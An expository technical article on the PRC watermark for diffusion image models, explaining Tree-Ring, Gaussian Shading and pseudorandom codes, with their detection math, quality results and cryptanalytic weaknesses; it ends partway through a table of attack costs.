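# The PRC watermark: an undetectable watermark for diffusion image models

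## Watermarks in the starting noise of a diffusion model

The PRC watermark marks the images that an AI model generates so that whoever holds a secret key can later recognise them. *An Undetectable Watermark for Generative Image Models* (Gunn, Zhao and Song, 2024) introduced it and appeared at the machine-learning conference ICLR in 2025. The method applies the mark to the random numbers from which the model starts, rather than to the finished picture. It uses a pseudorandom code (PRC) to set which of these numbers are positive and which are negative. A PRC is a keyed error-correcting code whose output looks like coin flips to anyone without the key. Without the key, marked images are meant to be indistinguishable from ordinary ones.

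Two earlier schemes, Tree-Ring and Gaussian Shading, also put watermarks in the starting noise. The PRC watermark takes its framework from Tree-Ring and its use of signs from Gaussian Shading, so comparing it with them shows most of what is new.

### From noise to image and back

A diffusion model is a neural network that has learned to remove noise from images. Given an array of pure noise and a text prompt, it removes a little noise at a time until a picture remains. Doing this on full-size images takes a lot of computation, so *High-Resolution Image Synthesis with Latent Diffusion Models* (2021) moved the process into the compressed space of an autoencoder. An autoencoder is a pair of networks. The encoder shrinks an image to a small array, called the latent, and the decoder expands the latent back into an image. In Stable Diffusion 2.1, the model that Gunn and colleagues used, the latent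 of a 512×512 colour image has 4×64×64 = 16,384 numbers, one forty-eighth as many as the image has pixel values.

Generation begins with the initial latent $z_T$: 16,384 independent draws from the standard Gaussian distribution, the bell curve with mean 0 and variance 1. At each step $t$ the network predicts the noise $\epsilon(z_t)$ still present. In DDIM, a widely used deterministic sampling method, that prediction yields a guess at the clean latent,

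$$\hat z_0 = \frac{z_t - \sqrt{1-\bar\alpha_t}\,\epsilon(z_t)}{\sqrt{\bar\alpha_t}},$$

where $\bar\alpha_t$ is a preset number that says how much of the picture is left at step $t$. The sampler then mixes a slightly smaller dose of the same predicted noise back in:

$$z_{t-1} = \sqrt{\bar\alpha_{t-1}}\,\hat z_0 + \sqrt{1-\bar\alpha_{t-1}}\,\epsilon(z_t).$$

After about fifty such steps, the decoder turns the result into an image. Nothing random happens after the start, so the prompt, the settings and the initial latent determine the image.

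Because the steps are deterministic, one can try to run them backwards, which is called inversion. Inversion encodes the image to get $z_0$, then computes from $z_0$ up to $z_T$ using the same formula with $t+1$ in place of $t-1$. The result is only approximate, because undoing a step exactly requires the network's noise prediction at the noisier point $z_{t+1}$, which is still unknown. DDIM inversion uses the prediction at $z_t$ instead and relies on the two predictions being close, and the small errors accumulate over the steps.

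Inversion is also inexact because the encoder does not perfectly undo the decoder, and because the person checking an image usually doesn't know the prompt and has to invert with an empty one. Users can also raise the guidance scale, a setting that makes the image follow the prompt more strictly, and Wen, Kirchenbauer and colleagues (2023) found in *Tree-Ring Watermarks* that a higher scale increases the inversion error. Gunn and colleagues used a more accurate inversion method by Hong and colleagues, which among other things adjusts the estimated clean latent by gradient descent until it decodes to the given image. Still, any watermark in the initial latent must tolerate many wrong values, even if nobody has cropped or compressed the image.

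### Marks added afterwards and marks in the noise

Most older watermarks are post-processing schemes, which slightly change a finished image, for instance by altering some of its frequency components. They work on any image, whatever its origin. In-processing schemes change the generator or its random input so that the generated image already contains the watermark.

A post-processing watermark scheme takes any image and returns a marked copy. The copy must differ from the original to carry a mark, so anyone who has the original can detect the mark by comparing the two files. Gunn and colleagues conclude that such a scheme cannot be undetectable without extra modelling assumptions. For example, one would have to assume that the observer never sees the original and that the alteration preserves the statistics of the model's images, which nobody can write down.

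The initial latent is a much more convenient place to hide a watermark, because its distribution is Gaussian by design and therefore known exactly. If a provider can choose a latent that carries a signal and still passes for Gaussian noise, the rest of the pipeline runs unchanged and the resulting images pass for unmarked ones. There is no unmarked original to compare with, since the marked image is the only one the model made from that latent.

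### What the watermark should do, and why anyone wants it hidden

Four properties recur in this literature.

- **Undetectability**: no efficient algorithm without the key can tell the watermarked model from the original, even after requesting many images and choosing each prompt in the light of the earlier results. "Efficient" means that the running time grows no faster than some power of the size of the latent.
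- **Robustness**: the detector still finds the mark after someone has edited the image or attacked it, as long as the image remains worth having.
- **False positive rate**: the probability that the detector declares an unmarked image marked.
- **Forgery**, also known as spoofing, is what a scheme should prevent: someone makes an image that the provider did not generate carry the provider's watermark, perhaps to embarrass the provider.

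Gunn and colleagues argue for undetectability largely on commercial grounds. Many watermarking methods existed in 2024, but they were not widely used, and the paper suggests two reasons. The first is concern about quality, since a company that has spent more than $100 million on training a model will not accept a visible change in its output. An undetectable watermark rules out a change in any quality score that a computer can calculate efficiently, including scores computed over thousands of images at once, because such a change could be used to detect the watermark.

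The other reason is that some customers will pay more for unmarked content. Gunn and colleagues give the example of a student who uses generative AI for class. This explanation is plausible, but they offer it only as a possibility and did not survey any providers. They propose giving the key only to mass distributors of information, such as Meta and X, which could then filter AI-generated disinformation. Nobody else could tell that a privately used image was watermarked. The proposal requires several large companies to keep the same key secret.

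No image provider appears to have announced that it uses the PRC watermark. The major deployment is Google's SynthID, a different technology. *SynthID-Image* (2025) describes it as a deep-learning system that had already marked over ten billion images and video frames. In October 2026 Google put the total at more than 180 billion pieces of content, according to gen-ai.news' *Google says 180 billion images and videos now carry SynthID watermarks* (2026), which also lists OpenAI and Nvidia as partners. Google opened the detector to the public at the same time, and Romero (2026), in *Google's SynthID AI content detector expands globally*, reported that it would soon cover Apple's models. Gunn and colleagues had nearly the opposite arrangement in mind. Once anyone can upload a picture and learn whether it carries a mark, the student no longer benefits from secrecy, and the remaining case for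 undetectability is mainly that it preserves image quality.

### Tree-Ring: a pattern in the frequencies

Wen and colleagues were the first to put a watermark in the initial latent. They take the Fourier transform of the noise, which writes it as a sum of waves of different frequencies. They then overwrite a disc of low frequencies around the centre with a fixed pattern, the key $k^*$, and leave everything outside the disc random. They transform the result back to get the initial latent and generate the image as usual. To detect the mark, the provider inverts the image, takes the Fourier transform of the estimated noise and measures how far the values in the disc are from the key.

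The reason for working with frequencies is that ordinary edits have simple effects there. Rotating an image rotates its Fourier transform, and shifting an image multiplies each coefficient by a complex number without changing its size. Wen and colleagues observed that these relations carry over, somewhat surprisingly, from the finished picture to the recovered noise. They built three versions of the key:

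- *Zeros* sets the whole disc to zero. Shifts, crops and rotations hardly matter to it, but a patch of zeros is very unlike Gaussian noise, and there is only one such key.
- *Rand* fills the disc with values drawn once from a Gaussian and then kept. It should disturb image quality least, and it has no protection against rotation.
- *Rings* uses concentric rings, with one constant value along each ring, drawn from a Gaussian. A rotated ring is the same ring, hence the design and the name.

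Gunn and colleagues describe Tree-Ring as setting concentric rings to zero, which conflates the first and third versions. This matters a little because their objection that the latent "significantly deviates" from a Gaussian applies most strongly to *Zeros* and much less to *Rand*.

The detector's threshold comes from a statistical test. Wen and colleagues assume that inverting an unmarked image gives Gaussian values $y_i$ in the disc, estimate their variance $\sigma^2$ from the image itself, and compute

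$$\eta = \frac{1}{\sigma^2}\sum_i |k_i^* - y_i|^2 .$$

Under the assumption, $\eta$ follows a noncentral chi-squared distribution, so one can compute the probability that an unmarked image would land this close to the key by chance. The provider picks an acceptable false positive rate and calls an image marked when that probability falls below it. The assumption held well on the natural images tested, but its support is only empirical. The test also works poorly for *Zeros*, because the estimated variance of a marked image is then close to zero.

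Tree-Ring carries no message, and its detector reports only whether the watermark is present. A provider could in principle give each user a separate key, but Wen and colleagues left open how many keys the scheme could support. The number is probably small. *Hidden in the Noise* (2024) cites work by Ci and colleagues in which Tree-Ring had difficulty distinguishing one key from another.

Even the discreet *Rand* version uses the same key for every image. Gaussian values in the disc are unremarkable in one image, but the repetition is noticeable when a thousand images have the same values at the same frequencies.

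### Gaussian Shading: a message in the signs

*Gaussian Shading* (Yang, Zeng and colleagues, 2024) is designed to embed a message in the latent without changing the latent's distribution. In the standard setting, the message has 256 bits, enough to identify a user. Marking an image takes four steps.

1. Copy each bit 64 times, which gives 16,384 bits, one for every number in the latent.
2. Encrypt the result with ChaCha20, a stream cipher. From a secret key and a second input called a nonce, the cipher produces a long string of random-looking bits, the keystream, and combines it with the copies by exclusive-or. The repetition disappears from view.
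3. Let each encrypted bit $b$ choose half of the bell curve, the negative half for 0 and the positive half for 1.
4. Draw the latent value at random from within the chosen half. With $u$ uniform between 0 and 1 and $\Phi^{-1}$ the inverse of the Gaussian's cumulative distribution function, the value is $z = \Phi^{-1}\!\left(\frac{u+b}{2}\right)$.

If the encrypted bits are fair coin flips, each half of the bell curve comes up equally often and the values are exactly Gaussian. Reading the message involves inverting the image, keeping only the signs, decrypting them, and taking a majority vote among the 64 copies of each bit. Because only the signs matter, the scheme tolerates inexact inversion, but it still needs the copies. On unedited images from Stable Diffusion 2.1, Yang and colleagues recovered 99.99% of the bits with 64 copies of each, but only about 94% when they embedded 4,096 bits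 with four copies of each.

Gaussian Shading calls its method "performance-lossless" and proves this by contradiction. Suppose an efficient tester could tell a marked image from an ordinary one. Sampling the latent, removing the noise and decoding are also efficient, so one could turn any string of bits into an image and run the tester on it. This would distinguish ChaCha20's output from true randomness. Cryptographers believe that is infeasible, so there is no such tester.

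### One image and many

The argument holds for a tester who looks at a single image. But a provider makes millions of images, and whether a tester can detect the watermark across many of them depends on what changes from one image to the next.

In the basic form of the scheme, the key, the nonce and the message are all fixed, so the encrypted string is the same every time, and so is the sign of every number in the latent. Only the magnitudes vary. The latents for all the images therefore lie in one secret region out of the $2^{16384}$ defined by the possible sign patterns (Gunn and colleagues call it a "quadrant"). If the region is chosen at random, a single latent drawn from it is perfectly Gaussian, but a second latent from the same region reveals the watermark because its signs match those of the first.

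An observer without the key can tell that two latents come from the same region by inverting the two images and comparing signs. The signs of two independent latents agree in about 8,192 of the 16,384 positions, with a standard deviation of 64, while two latents from the same region agree everywhere. Suppose inversion is poor and gets a fifth of the signs wrong in each image, independently. Two signs from the same region then still match when both are right or both are wrong, which happens with probability $0.8^2 + 0.2^2 = 0.68$, or in about 11,140 positions. That is 46 standard deviations above chance.

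*Towards A Correct Usage of Cryptography in Semantic Watermarks for Diffusion Models* (Thietke, Müller and colleagues, 2025) turns this observation into a formal attack and gives a fix. Its security definition lets the adversary collect marked images before the test. Gaussian Shading fails to meet this definition if a nonce ever repeats, but meets it if the provider picks a new nonce for every image, even with the same key.

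The fault therefore lies in how one runs Gaussian Shading, which the original paper did not settle, mentioning key management only briefly as a limitation. The published code draws a new key for each image, but Gunn and colleagues used one key for many images in their comparisons because they took that to be the intended use. Thietke and colleagues object that reusing a key puts Gaussian Shading at a disadvantage, and they regard a direct comparison of the two schemes as still open. Their objection seems fair, and it applies to every measured gap in quality between the PRC watermark and Gaussian Shading.

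The two are still not equivalent in practice, however. If each image has a fresh nonce, the provider needs that nonce to read the mark, but the image arrives without it. The provider cannot write the nonce unencrypted into the latent, because it would have to be repeated to survive inversion, and the repetition would be detectable. The provider must therefore store the nonce of every image it has made and try them all on each image it checks. Each additional try is another chance of a false match, so the detection threshold has to rise as the archive grows. *Provably Secure Diffusion Watermarking Against Removal Adversaries with Batched Detector Access* (2026) notes that practical deployments frequently use a small pool of nonces, or a static one, to avoid the search, which brings back the original weakness.

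Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2025), several of whom helped invent Gaussian Shading, acknowledge in *Gaussian Shading++* that the original needs a unique key for each image, and they credit the PRC watermark with removing that need. The PRC watermark draws fresh randomness for every image and hides it in the signs of the starting noise, in a form that a detector can recognise with one fixed key despite inversion errors.

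## How the PRC watermark is embedded, detected and read

A detector can recognise every marked image with one key only if all the marked latents share some structure. Undetectability requires that nobody without the key can find that structure. *Pseudorandom Error-Correcting Codes* (Christ and Gunn, 2024) defined a kind of code that meets both requirements and showed how to build it. Its main application was text, where codewords can replace the random bits a language model uses to choose its words. Gunn and colleagues used codewords to replace the random signs of a diffusion model's initial latent.

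### A code that looks random

An error-correcting code adds redundancy to a message so that the receiver can repair damage. The redundancy is usually easy to see, like the 64 copies of each bit in Gaussian Shading before encryption. A pseudorandom code hides it from anyone without the key. The definition has three conditions:

- **Robustness**: the key holder almost always recovers the message from a codeword that contains a limited number of errors.
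- **Soundness**: given any string fixed in advance, the decoder almost always reports that there is no message.
- **Pseudorandomness**: without the key, no efficient algorithm can tell the encoder from a source of fresh random strings, even after requesting many outputs.

A simple scheme shows why the first and last conditions conflict. Each codeword starts with $\ell$ random bits, and a keyed pseudorandom function computes every later bit from the $\ell$ bits before it. The key holder recomputes the bits and counts how many agree. A single wrong bit can affect $\ell+1$ comparisons, so the scheme survives only error rates well below $1/\ell$. A smaller $\ell$ tolerates more errors, but after about $2^{\ell/2}$ codewords some run of $\ell$ bits occurs twice, followed by the same bit both times. Such correlations expose the code. Tolerating 7% wrong bits would require $\ell$ below 14, and the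 first repeats would then appear within roughly a hundred codewords.

Christ and Gunn instead start from a standard cryptographic assumption called learning parity with noise. They multiply a random matrix $G$ of zeros and ones by a random vector $s$, adding modulo 2 so that $1+1=0$, then flip a small share of the resulting bits at random. The assumption is that no efficient algorithm can tell the result from random bits, even if it knows $G$. A provider who knows only $G$ therefore cannot recognise its own codewords either.

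The provider therefore needs an extra secret, which is a set of sparse parity checks. A parity check is a set of $t$ codeword positions whose bits, before noise and masking, sum to an even number. The number $t$ is called the sparsity, and Gunn and colleagues mostly use $t=3$. Each check becomes a row with $t$ ones in a secret matrix $P$, and $G$ is a random matrix subject to $PG=0$, so every product $Gs$ satisfies every check. The key holder tests a string by counting how many checks hold. About half hold by chance in random bits, but clearly more than half hold in a lightly damaged codeword. Anyone else would first have to find the checks, which gets harder as $t$ grows.

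### Generating the key

The key generator takes the length $n$ of the latent, the length of the message, the desired false positive rate $F$ and the sparsity $t$. It derives the other sizes from these:

$$\lambda=\Big\lfloor\log_2\tbinom{n}{t}\Big\rfloor,\qquad \eta=1-2^{-1/\lambda},\qquad k=\text{message length}+\lambda+\lceil\log_2(1/F)\rceil,\qquad r=n-k-\lambda.$$

Here $\lambda$ is the number of fresh random bits for each image, $\eta$ is the rate of deliberately added noise, $k$ is the number of bits that go into a codeword, and $r$ is the number of parity checks. With $n=16{,}384$, $t=3$, $F=1\%$ and a 512-bit message, $\lambda$ is 39, $\eta$ is about 1.8%, $k$ is $512+39+7=558$, and $r$ is 15,787.

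The generator then works in four steps.

1. Draw $n$ random bits, the one-time pad $\mathrm{otp}$, and $\lceil\log_2(1/F)\rceil$ random test bits, seven in the example.
2. Fill a matrix $G_0$ of $n-r=597$ rows with random bits.
3. Add the remaining 15,787 rows one by one. For each new row, pick $t-1$ of the existing rows at random and add them up modulo 2. The positions of those rows together with the position of the new row form one parity check, because the new row cancels the sum of the others.
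4. Shuffle the rows of $G$, and the positions in $P$ to match.

$G$ needs one column for each of the $k$ bits that go into a codeword. The published listing gives $G_0$ only $\lambda$ columns, which cannot be right for a scheme that encodes a message. *Cryptanalysis of LDPC-Based Pseudorandom Error-Correcting Codes* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2025) describes the matrix with $k$ columns.

### From codeword to latent

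To mark an image, the provider writes the test bits, $\lambda$ fresh random bits and the message one after another into a vector $y$. The codeword is

$$c = Gy\oplus e\oplus \mathrm{otp},$$

where $\oplus$ is addition modulo 2 and each bit of the noise $e$ is 1 with probability $\eta$. In the example, the noise flips about 290 of the 16,384 bits. Because the provider draws new random bits and new noise for every image, two images with the same message get different signs.

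The noise keeps the pattern secret. Without it, any two codewords would differ by a combination of the 558 columns of $G$, and ordinary linear algebra on a few hundred codewords would reveal the pattern.

The random pad prevents any one string from being accepted under every key. Without it, the detector would always accept a string of zeros, which satisfies every parity check under every key. The term "pad" is used loosely, since the pad is part of the key and is the same for every codeword.

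Next, the provider writes each bit as a sign, $\bar c_i=(-1)^{c_i}$, draws fresh standard Gaussian values $g_1,\dots,g_n$ and sets

$$z_i=\bar c_i\cdot|g_i| .$$

As in Gaussian Shading, truly random signs would make the latent exactly Gaussian, because the sign of a Gaussian value is independent of its magnitude. The signs $\bar c_i$ are only pseudorandom, so distinguishing the latent from Gaussian noise is as hard as distinguishing the codeword from random bits. Embedding the watermark doesn't require retraining the model.

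### Detecting the mark

Detection begins with inversion, which gives an estimate $z'$ of the initial latent. A simple detector would keep only the signs of $z'$. But a value of 2.5 is strong evidence that the original was positive, while a value of 0.05 could easily have crossed zero through a small error. Gunn and colleagues therefore compute an expected sign. They model the original coordinate $z$ as standard Gaussian and the estimate as $z$ plus a Gaussian error with standard deviation $\sigma$. Given $z'$, the original then has mean $z'/(1+\sigma^2)$ and variance $\sigma^2/(1+\sigma^2)$. If $u$ is this mean divided by the standard deviation, the expected sign, or soft sign, is

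$$s=\operatorname{erf}\!\big(u/\sqrt{2}\big),\qquad u=\frac{z'}{\sigma\sqrt{1+\sigma^2}}.$$

The error function $\operatorname{erf}$ is a rescaled cumulative bell curve that runs from $-1$ to 1. With the default $\sigma=\sqrt{3/2}$, estimates of 0.1, 1 and 2 give soft signs of 0.04, 0.39 and 0.70. Under the model, this $\sigma$ corresponds to 28% wrong signs, so the default is meant for damaged images. A user who expects no damage can set $\sigma=0$, which makes every soft sign $+1$ or $-1$.

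The detector then removes the pad by reversing $s_i$ wherever $\mathrm{otp}_i=1$, and multiplies by $1-2\eta$ to allow for the deliberate noise. For each check $w$ it computes the product

$$\hat s_w=\prod_{i\in w}s_i .$$

Bits with an even sum correspond to signs whose product is $+1$, so $(1+\hat s_w)/2$ is the estimated probability that the check holds. If one position is very uncertain, $\hat s_w$ is close to zero and the check has little influence.

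The detector adds up the logarithms of these probabilities and declares the image marked if

$$\sum_{w}\log\frac{1+\hat s_w}{2}\;\ge\;\sqrt{C\log(1/F)}+\frac12\sum_{w}\log\frac{1-\hat s_w^2}{4},\qquad C=\frac12\sum_w\log^2\frac{1+\hat s_w}{1-\hat s_w}.$$

This is simpler than it looks. Let $L_w=\frac12\log\frac{1+\hat s_w}{1-\hat s_w}$, half the log-odds that check $w$ holds. Moving the last sum to the left gives

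$$\sum_w L_w\;\ge\;\sqrt{2\log(1/F)\sum_w L_w^2}.$$

Checks that probably hold increase the left side, and checks that probably fail reduce it. The right side is a threshold that the sum rarely reaches by chance.

### Why the false positive rate is at most F

Gunn and colleagues prove that, for any image fixed before the key is randomly generated, the detector declares it marked with probability at most $F$. The bound depends on the pad, which multiplies $\hat s_w$ for each check by $+1$ or $-1$, according to the pad bits at the check's positions. The checks are linearly independent because step 3 of key generation gives each one a position that no earlier check contains. Since the pad is also uniformly random, these signs are independent fair coin flips.

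Flipping the sign of $\hat s_w$ flips the sign of $L_w$ without changing its magnitude. So for an image unrelated to the key, the left side of the inequality is a sum of terms with fixed magnitudes and random signs. A version of Hoeffding's inequality bounds the probability that such a sum reaches $\tau$ by $\exp\!\left(-\tau^2/(2\sum_w L_w^2)\right)$. Setting this bound equal to $F$ and solving for $\tau$ gives the threshold above.

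The proof of the bound on false positives makes no assumption about what unmarked images look like or what errors inversion introduces. Tree-Ring's threshold, by contrast, assumes that inverting an unmarked image gives Gaussian noise. A bad choice of $\sigma$ makes the PRC detector miss more marked images, but it does not loosen that bound.

However, the theorem covers only images that do not depend on the key. An ordinary photograph qualifies, but an image assembled from marked images, or adjusted in response to the detector's answers, may not. The probability in the theorem is also taken over the random draw of the key, whereas a provider will draw one key and check many images with it. At $F=1\%$, a million photographs produce at most 10,000 false alarms on average over keys, but an unlucky key could produce more. A large platform would want a much smaller $F$.

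### A worked example

This illustration uses hard decisions, which means that it keeps only the signs and counts the checks that hold. If every check has the same weight, the detector's threshold becomes a share of

$$\frac12+\sqrt{\frac{\ln(1/F)}{2r}} .$$

With $F=1\%$ and 15,787 checks, this is 51.2% of them, or 8,085. In an unmarked image, 50% of the checks hold on average, with a standard deviation of 0.4 percentage points.

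Now suppose that each bit of a marked image is wrong independently with probability $p$. A check still holds if an even number of its $t$ bits are wrong. In terms of signs, an error multiplies the product by $-1$, so each position contributes an average factor of $1-2p$, and

$$\Pr[\text{check holds}]=\frac{1+(1-2p)^t}{2}.$$

Measurements on Stable Diffusion 2.1 give realistic values for $p$. In their cryptanalysis, Wang and colleagues found errors in 1.8% of the codeword bits before generation, due to the deliberate noise, and in 7.4% after inversion. In *The Coding Limits of Robust Watermarking for Generative Models*, Francati, Pawar and colleagues (2025) applied Gaussian noise, blur and adjustments of colour and contrast, and found that at most 26% of the latent's signs changed. The table treats the 7.4% and 26% figures as the total error. Its last column gives the error rate at which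 the expected share of satisfied checks falls to the threshold.

| Sparsity | Checks that hold at 7.4% error | Checks that hold at 26% error | Error rate at the threshold |
|---|---|---|---|
| $t=3$ | 80.9% | 55.5% | 35.5% |
| $t=5$ | 72.4% | 51.3% | 26% |
| $t=7$ | 66.3% | 50.3% | 21% |

On an unedited image, the detector works easily at all three settings. Gunn and colleagues also report that their detector still works at $t=7$ on unaltered images. At 26% error, the result for $t=3$ is still about 14 standard deviations above chance, but the result for $t=7$ is less than one standard deviation above it, so the watermark can't be detected. The 26% excludes the noise that the encoder adds deliberately, but including it lowers the share for $t=3$ only to 55.0%.

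In this formula, each additional position in a check multiplies the signal by $1-2p$, which is 0.85 for a clean image but only 0.48 at 26% error. A larger $t$ makes the checks harder to discover, but it also makes the watermark less robust.

The choice of threshold matters too. Christ and Gunn originally required the share of checks that hold to exceed one half by $r^{-1/4}$. This suits a proof about very long codewords, but with 15,787 checks it means 58.9%, and a $t=3$ watermark with 26% error would fail. They also made a mistake in working out which sparsities their rule allows. The correct condition, as Wang and colleagues showed, is

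$$t<\frac{\frac14\log_2 r-1}{\log_2\!\big(1/(1-2p)\big)} .$$

At 26% error this limits $t$ to 2, whereas the original formula would have allowed 4. Gunn and colleagues instead derived the threshold from the chosen false positive rate, which made $t=3$ workable at this error rate. Their soft signs also help, because they give the least weight to coordinates near zero, where wrong signs are most common.

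The shuffle in key generation makes the assumption of independent errors more reasonable. An edit often damages neighbouring parts of the latent together, but the shuffle scatters the positions of each check, so they seldom lie in the same damaged area.

### Reading the message

Detection requires only $P$, the pad and the noise rate. To read the message, the decoder must also recover the vector $y$ that went into the codeword. It starts from the same soft signs and improves them by belief propagation. This algorithm estimates each bit in a check from the other bits in that check. If two bits of a three-bit check are probably 0 and 1, for instance, the third is probably 1. The algorithm adds the estimates from all the checks that contain a bit to the original estimate for that bit, then repeats the process with the improved estimates. Gunn and colleagues allow at most $\lfloor\log_t n\rfloor$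 rounds, which is eight for $t=3$.

A second procedure, ordered statistics decoding, then takes the positions with the most certain values, assumes they are correct, and solves linear equations for $y$. If the test bits in this $y$ match those in the key, the decoder outputs the message. Otherwise, it reports that there is no message. For an image unrelated to the key, all seven test bits match by chance with probability $2^{-7}$, or 0.8%, which keeps the decoder's false positive rate below 1% as well.

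Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026), who propose a rival scheme in *Confidential Error-Correcting Codes*, object that test bits weaken error correction because they take up room in the code. This is true, but the effect should be small because each test bit removes one of the 15,787 parity checks, and even $F=10^{-9}$ requires only 30 test bits.

The main weakness of belief propagation is that it needs a small $t$. According to Christ and Gunn, it fails at error rates beyond the order of $(\log t)/t$. For long messages, they avoided belief propagation by using the pseudorandom code to encode only a short random seed. A pseudorandom generator expands the seed into a mask, which hides the message after an ordinary error-correcting code has encoded it. Gunn and colleagues decided against this method because it needs longer codewords, and the latent has room for only 16,384 bits.

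In experiments, the decoder recovered 512-bit messages from attacked images almost as reliably as the detector found the watermark, though more slowly. Such a message could hold a user ID, a timestamp or a digital signature. On unattacked images, the decoder could reliably read up to about 2,500 bits, with $t=4$, $F=10^{-9}$ and $\sigma=0$. A longer message leaves fewer parity checks, in this case about 13,750, so it can survive less damage.

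Wang and colleagues tested the PRC decoder with 256-bit messages, counting a success only if every bit was right. It succeeded on 99.94% of unedited images, and there were no false positives on 10,000 unmarked ones. The success rate began to fall when 33% of the latent's signs were wrong and reached zero near 39%. Beyond that point, a provider can no longer read from the watermark who made the image, though the detector may still detect the watermark.

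## What undetectability promises and how far it holds

Gunn and colleagues state undetectability as a theorem about an adversary who can query either the original model or the watermarked one, without the key, and has to guess which it is. If the pseudorandom code is secure, then for every efficient algorithm $\mathcal A$ that the adversary might use and every constant $c>0$

$$\Big|\Pr\big[\mathcal A^{\mathsf{Marked}_k}(1^n)=1\big]-\Pr\big[\mathcal A^{\mathsf{Original}}(1^n)=1\big]\Big|\le O(n^{-c}).$$

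The superscript is the model that $\mathcal A$ can query, and an output of 1 means the guess "marked". The first probability is also taken over the random choice of the key $k$. By convention, the input $1^n$ lets $\mathcal A$ run in time polynomial in $n$, the size of the latent. In words, the adversary guesses "marked" almost equally often for both models, and the difference shrinks faster than any fixed power of $1/n$.

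### Why detecting the mark would break the code

The proof is by contradiction, like the one for Gaussian Shading. Suppose some $\mathcal A$ could tell the watermarked model from the original. To test whether an unknown source produces codewords or random bits, one could use its strings as the signs of the initial latents and run $\mathcal A$ on the resulting images. Random strings reproduce the original model exactly, and codewords reproduce the watermarked one, so $\mathcal A$ would also distinguish codewords from random bits. Since generating an image is efficient, this would contradict the pseudorandomness of the code.

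A pseudorandom code remains pseudorandom over many outputs, so the proof covers many images made with one key. The proof assumes only that the diffusion model runs fast, and it holds even if the adversary knows the model's weights and inverts every image.

That leaves the security of the code, which Christ and Gunn prove under either of two assumptions about learning parity with noise (LPN). The first is that no algorithm can solve LPN with an $m$-bit secret in time $2^{O(\sqrt m)}$. The square root appears because each codeword contains only about $\log^2 n$ secret random bits, so an adversary with time polynomial in $n$ has time $2^{O(\sqrt m)}$ in terms of the secret's length. The second option assumes only that LPN is hard for polynomial-time algorithms, but adds the planted XOR assumption, which is that nobody can efficiently tell a random matrix from one with a hidden sparse set of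 rows that sum to zero.

### What follows for image quality

Any efficient quality score could serve as a detector, so the theorem also rules out any loss of quality that such a score, existing or future, could measure. Gunn and colleagues therefore ran their quality tests only to check whether the code is secure enough at the size they used. They set $t=3$, embedded 512 random bits in each image, and took prompts from COCO photo captions and the Stable Diffusion Prompts (SDP) set. Their main measure, the Fréchet Inception Distance (FID), compares the statistics of a set of images with those of a reference set, which consisted of real photographs for COCO and 8,000 unmarked images from the same model for SDP. CLIP Score measures how well an image fits its prompt, and Inception Score is higher when images are recognisable and varied. DwtDct, in the last column, is an older post-processing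 scheme.

| Measure | Unmarked | PRC | Tree-Ring | Gaussian Shading | DwtDct |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| FID, SDP (lower is better) | 63.5 | 63.7 | 68.7 | 69.9 | 63.7 |
| FID, COCO (lower is better) | 76.4 | 76.6 | 77.3 | 77.9 | 76.6 |
| CLIP Score, SDP (higher is better) | 0.612 | 0.615 | 0.596 | 0.613 | 0.605 |
| Inception Score, SDP (higher is better) | 7.50 | 7.50 | 7.42 | 7.30 | 7.13 |

The standard errors of the FID values lie between 0.1 and 0.4, so the PRC watermark's difference of 0.3 on SDP is within the noise, while Gaussian Shading's 6.5 is far outside it. DwtDct does as well as the PRC watermark on FID but worse on Inception Score. Of the nine schemes tested, only the PRC watermark kept all three measures intact on both sets. Unmarked images should score close to zero against images from the same model, so the 63.5 probably reflects the small sample of 500 images. The test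 is fairly coarse, and a real change of less than about one point could have gone unnoticed.

A second test measured variety. For each of ten prompts, the team generated 100 images and computed LPIPS, a measure of perceptual difference, for every pair. The average was 0.757 for unmarked images, 0.759 for the PRC watermark and 0.650 for Gaussian Shading. The loss of variety is visible in a series of pictures of a rose breaking through ice, where the flower is in the same place in every Gaussian Shading image. The Gaussian Shading results come from using one fixed key, the use that Thietke and colleagues object to.

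Finally, the team trained ResNet18, a standard image classifier, on 7,500 marked and 7,500 unmarked images. With the PRC watermark, the network slowly memorized the training images but classified new ones with only 50% accuracy, which is chance. With every other scheme tested, it classified new images perfectly. Even when the other schemes chose at random among ten keys for each image, ResNet18 soon learned to detect them. This matters for providers who would run Gaussian Shading with a small pool of nonces.

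### How hard the search is at real sizes

The theorem describes what happens as $n$ grows, and it requires the sparsity $t$ to grow too, roughly like $\log n$. If $t$ stays at 3, an attacker can find the parity checks in polynomial time, so the code is not pseudorandom in the formal sense. Most of the experiments use $t = 3$, so the theorem does not strictly apply to the watermark they test.

Gunn and colleagues estimate that an adversary without the key can find a parity check in $O(n^{t-1})$ steps by trying sets of $t$ positions, because there are on the order of $n^t$ sets and nearly $n$ of them are real checks. With $n=2^{14}$, this gives about $2^{28}$ steps (270 million) at $t=3$ and $2^{84}$ at $t=7$. Since the order of the positions does not matter, there are only about $2^{25}$ and $2^{72}$ sets to try, though the adversary must compare each set with many images. Gunn and colleagues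 did not try to optimise the search and say that faster ones may exist. They recommend $t=7$ for cryptographic undetectability and warn against using the scheme in its current form where undetectability is critical, as in steganography, the hiding of secret messages in innocent-looking content.

Gunn and co-authors are more direct about $t=3$ in a later paper, *Improved Pseudorandom Codes from Permuted Puzzles* (Christ, Golowich and colleagues, 2025). They point out that an attacker can recover the detection key from watermarked images alone by trying all $n^3$ possible checks. The checks are the same for every image, so after one successful search the attacker could build a detector and give it to everyone. The student who wants to use AI without a teacher noticing would then lose the protection that undetectability was supposed to provide.

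A small $t$ also leaves each codeword with few fresh random bits, only 39 at $t=3$. If a provider embeds the same message in every image, about one pair among a million images can be expected to share all 39. Those two images start from nearly the same signs, differing only by the deliberate noise, and comparing their inverted latents would reveal the similarity. At $t=7$ each codeword has 86 fresh bits, and the problem disappears.

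### Attacks with a published encoding key

Wang and colleagues made the first systematic attempt to break the code, in a paper accepted for USENIX Security 2026. They assume a more powerful adversary who knows the matrix $G$ and the pad. In this public-key setting, anyone can embed a mark, but only the holder of the parity checks, perhaps a regulator, can detect it. Christ and Gunn designed their code to allow this, but the image watermark doesn't use it. Gunn and colleagues put $G$, the pad and the checks into a single secret key, so the attacks below don't work directly against a provider that keeps this key secret.

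The table compares the estimated number of operations with and without that secrecy. Its last two columns cover the weak keys and the removal attack described below.

| Sparsity | Search without any key | Finding checks from a published encoding key | Keys with repeated rows | Recovering one image's noise |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $t=3$ | $2^{28}$ | $2^{22}$ | 99% | $2^{57}$ |
| $t=4$ | $2^{42}$ | $2^{28}$ | 1 in 230 | $2^{53}$ |
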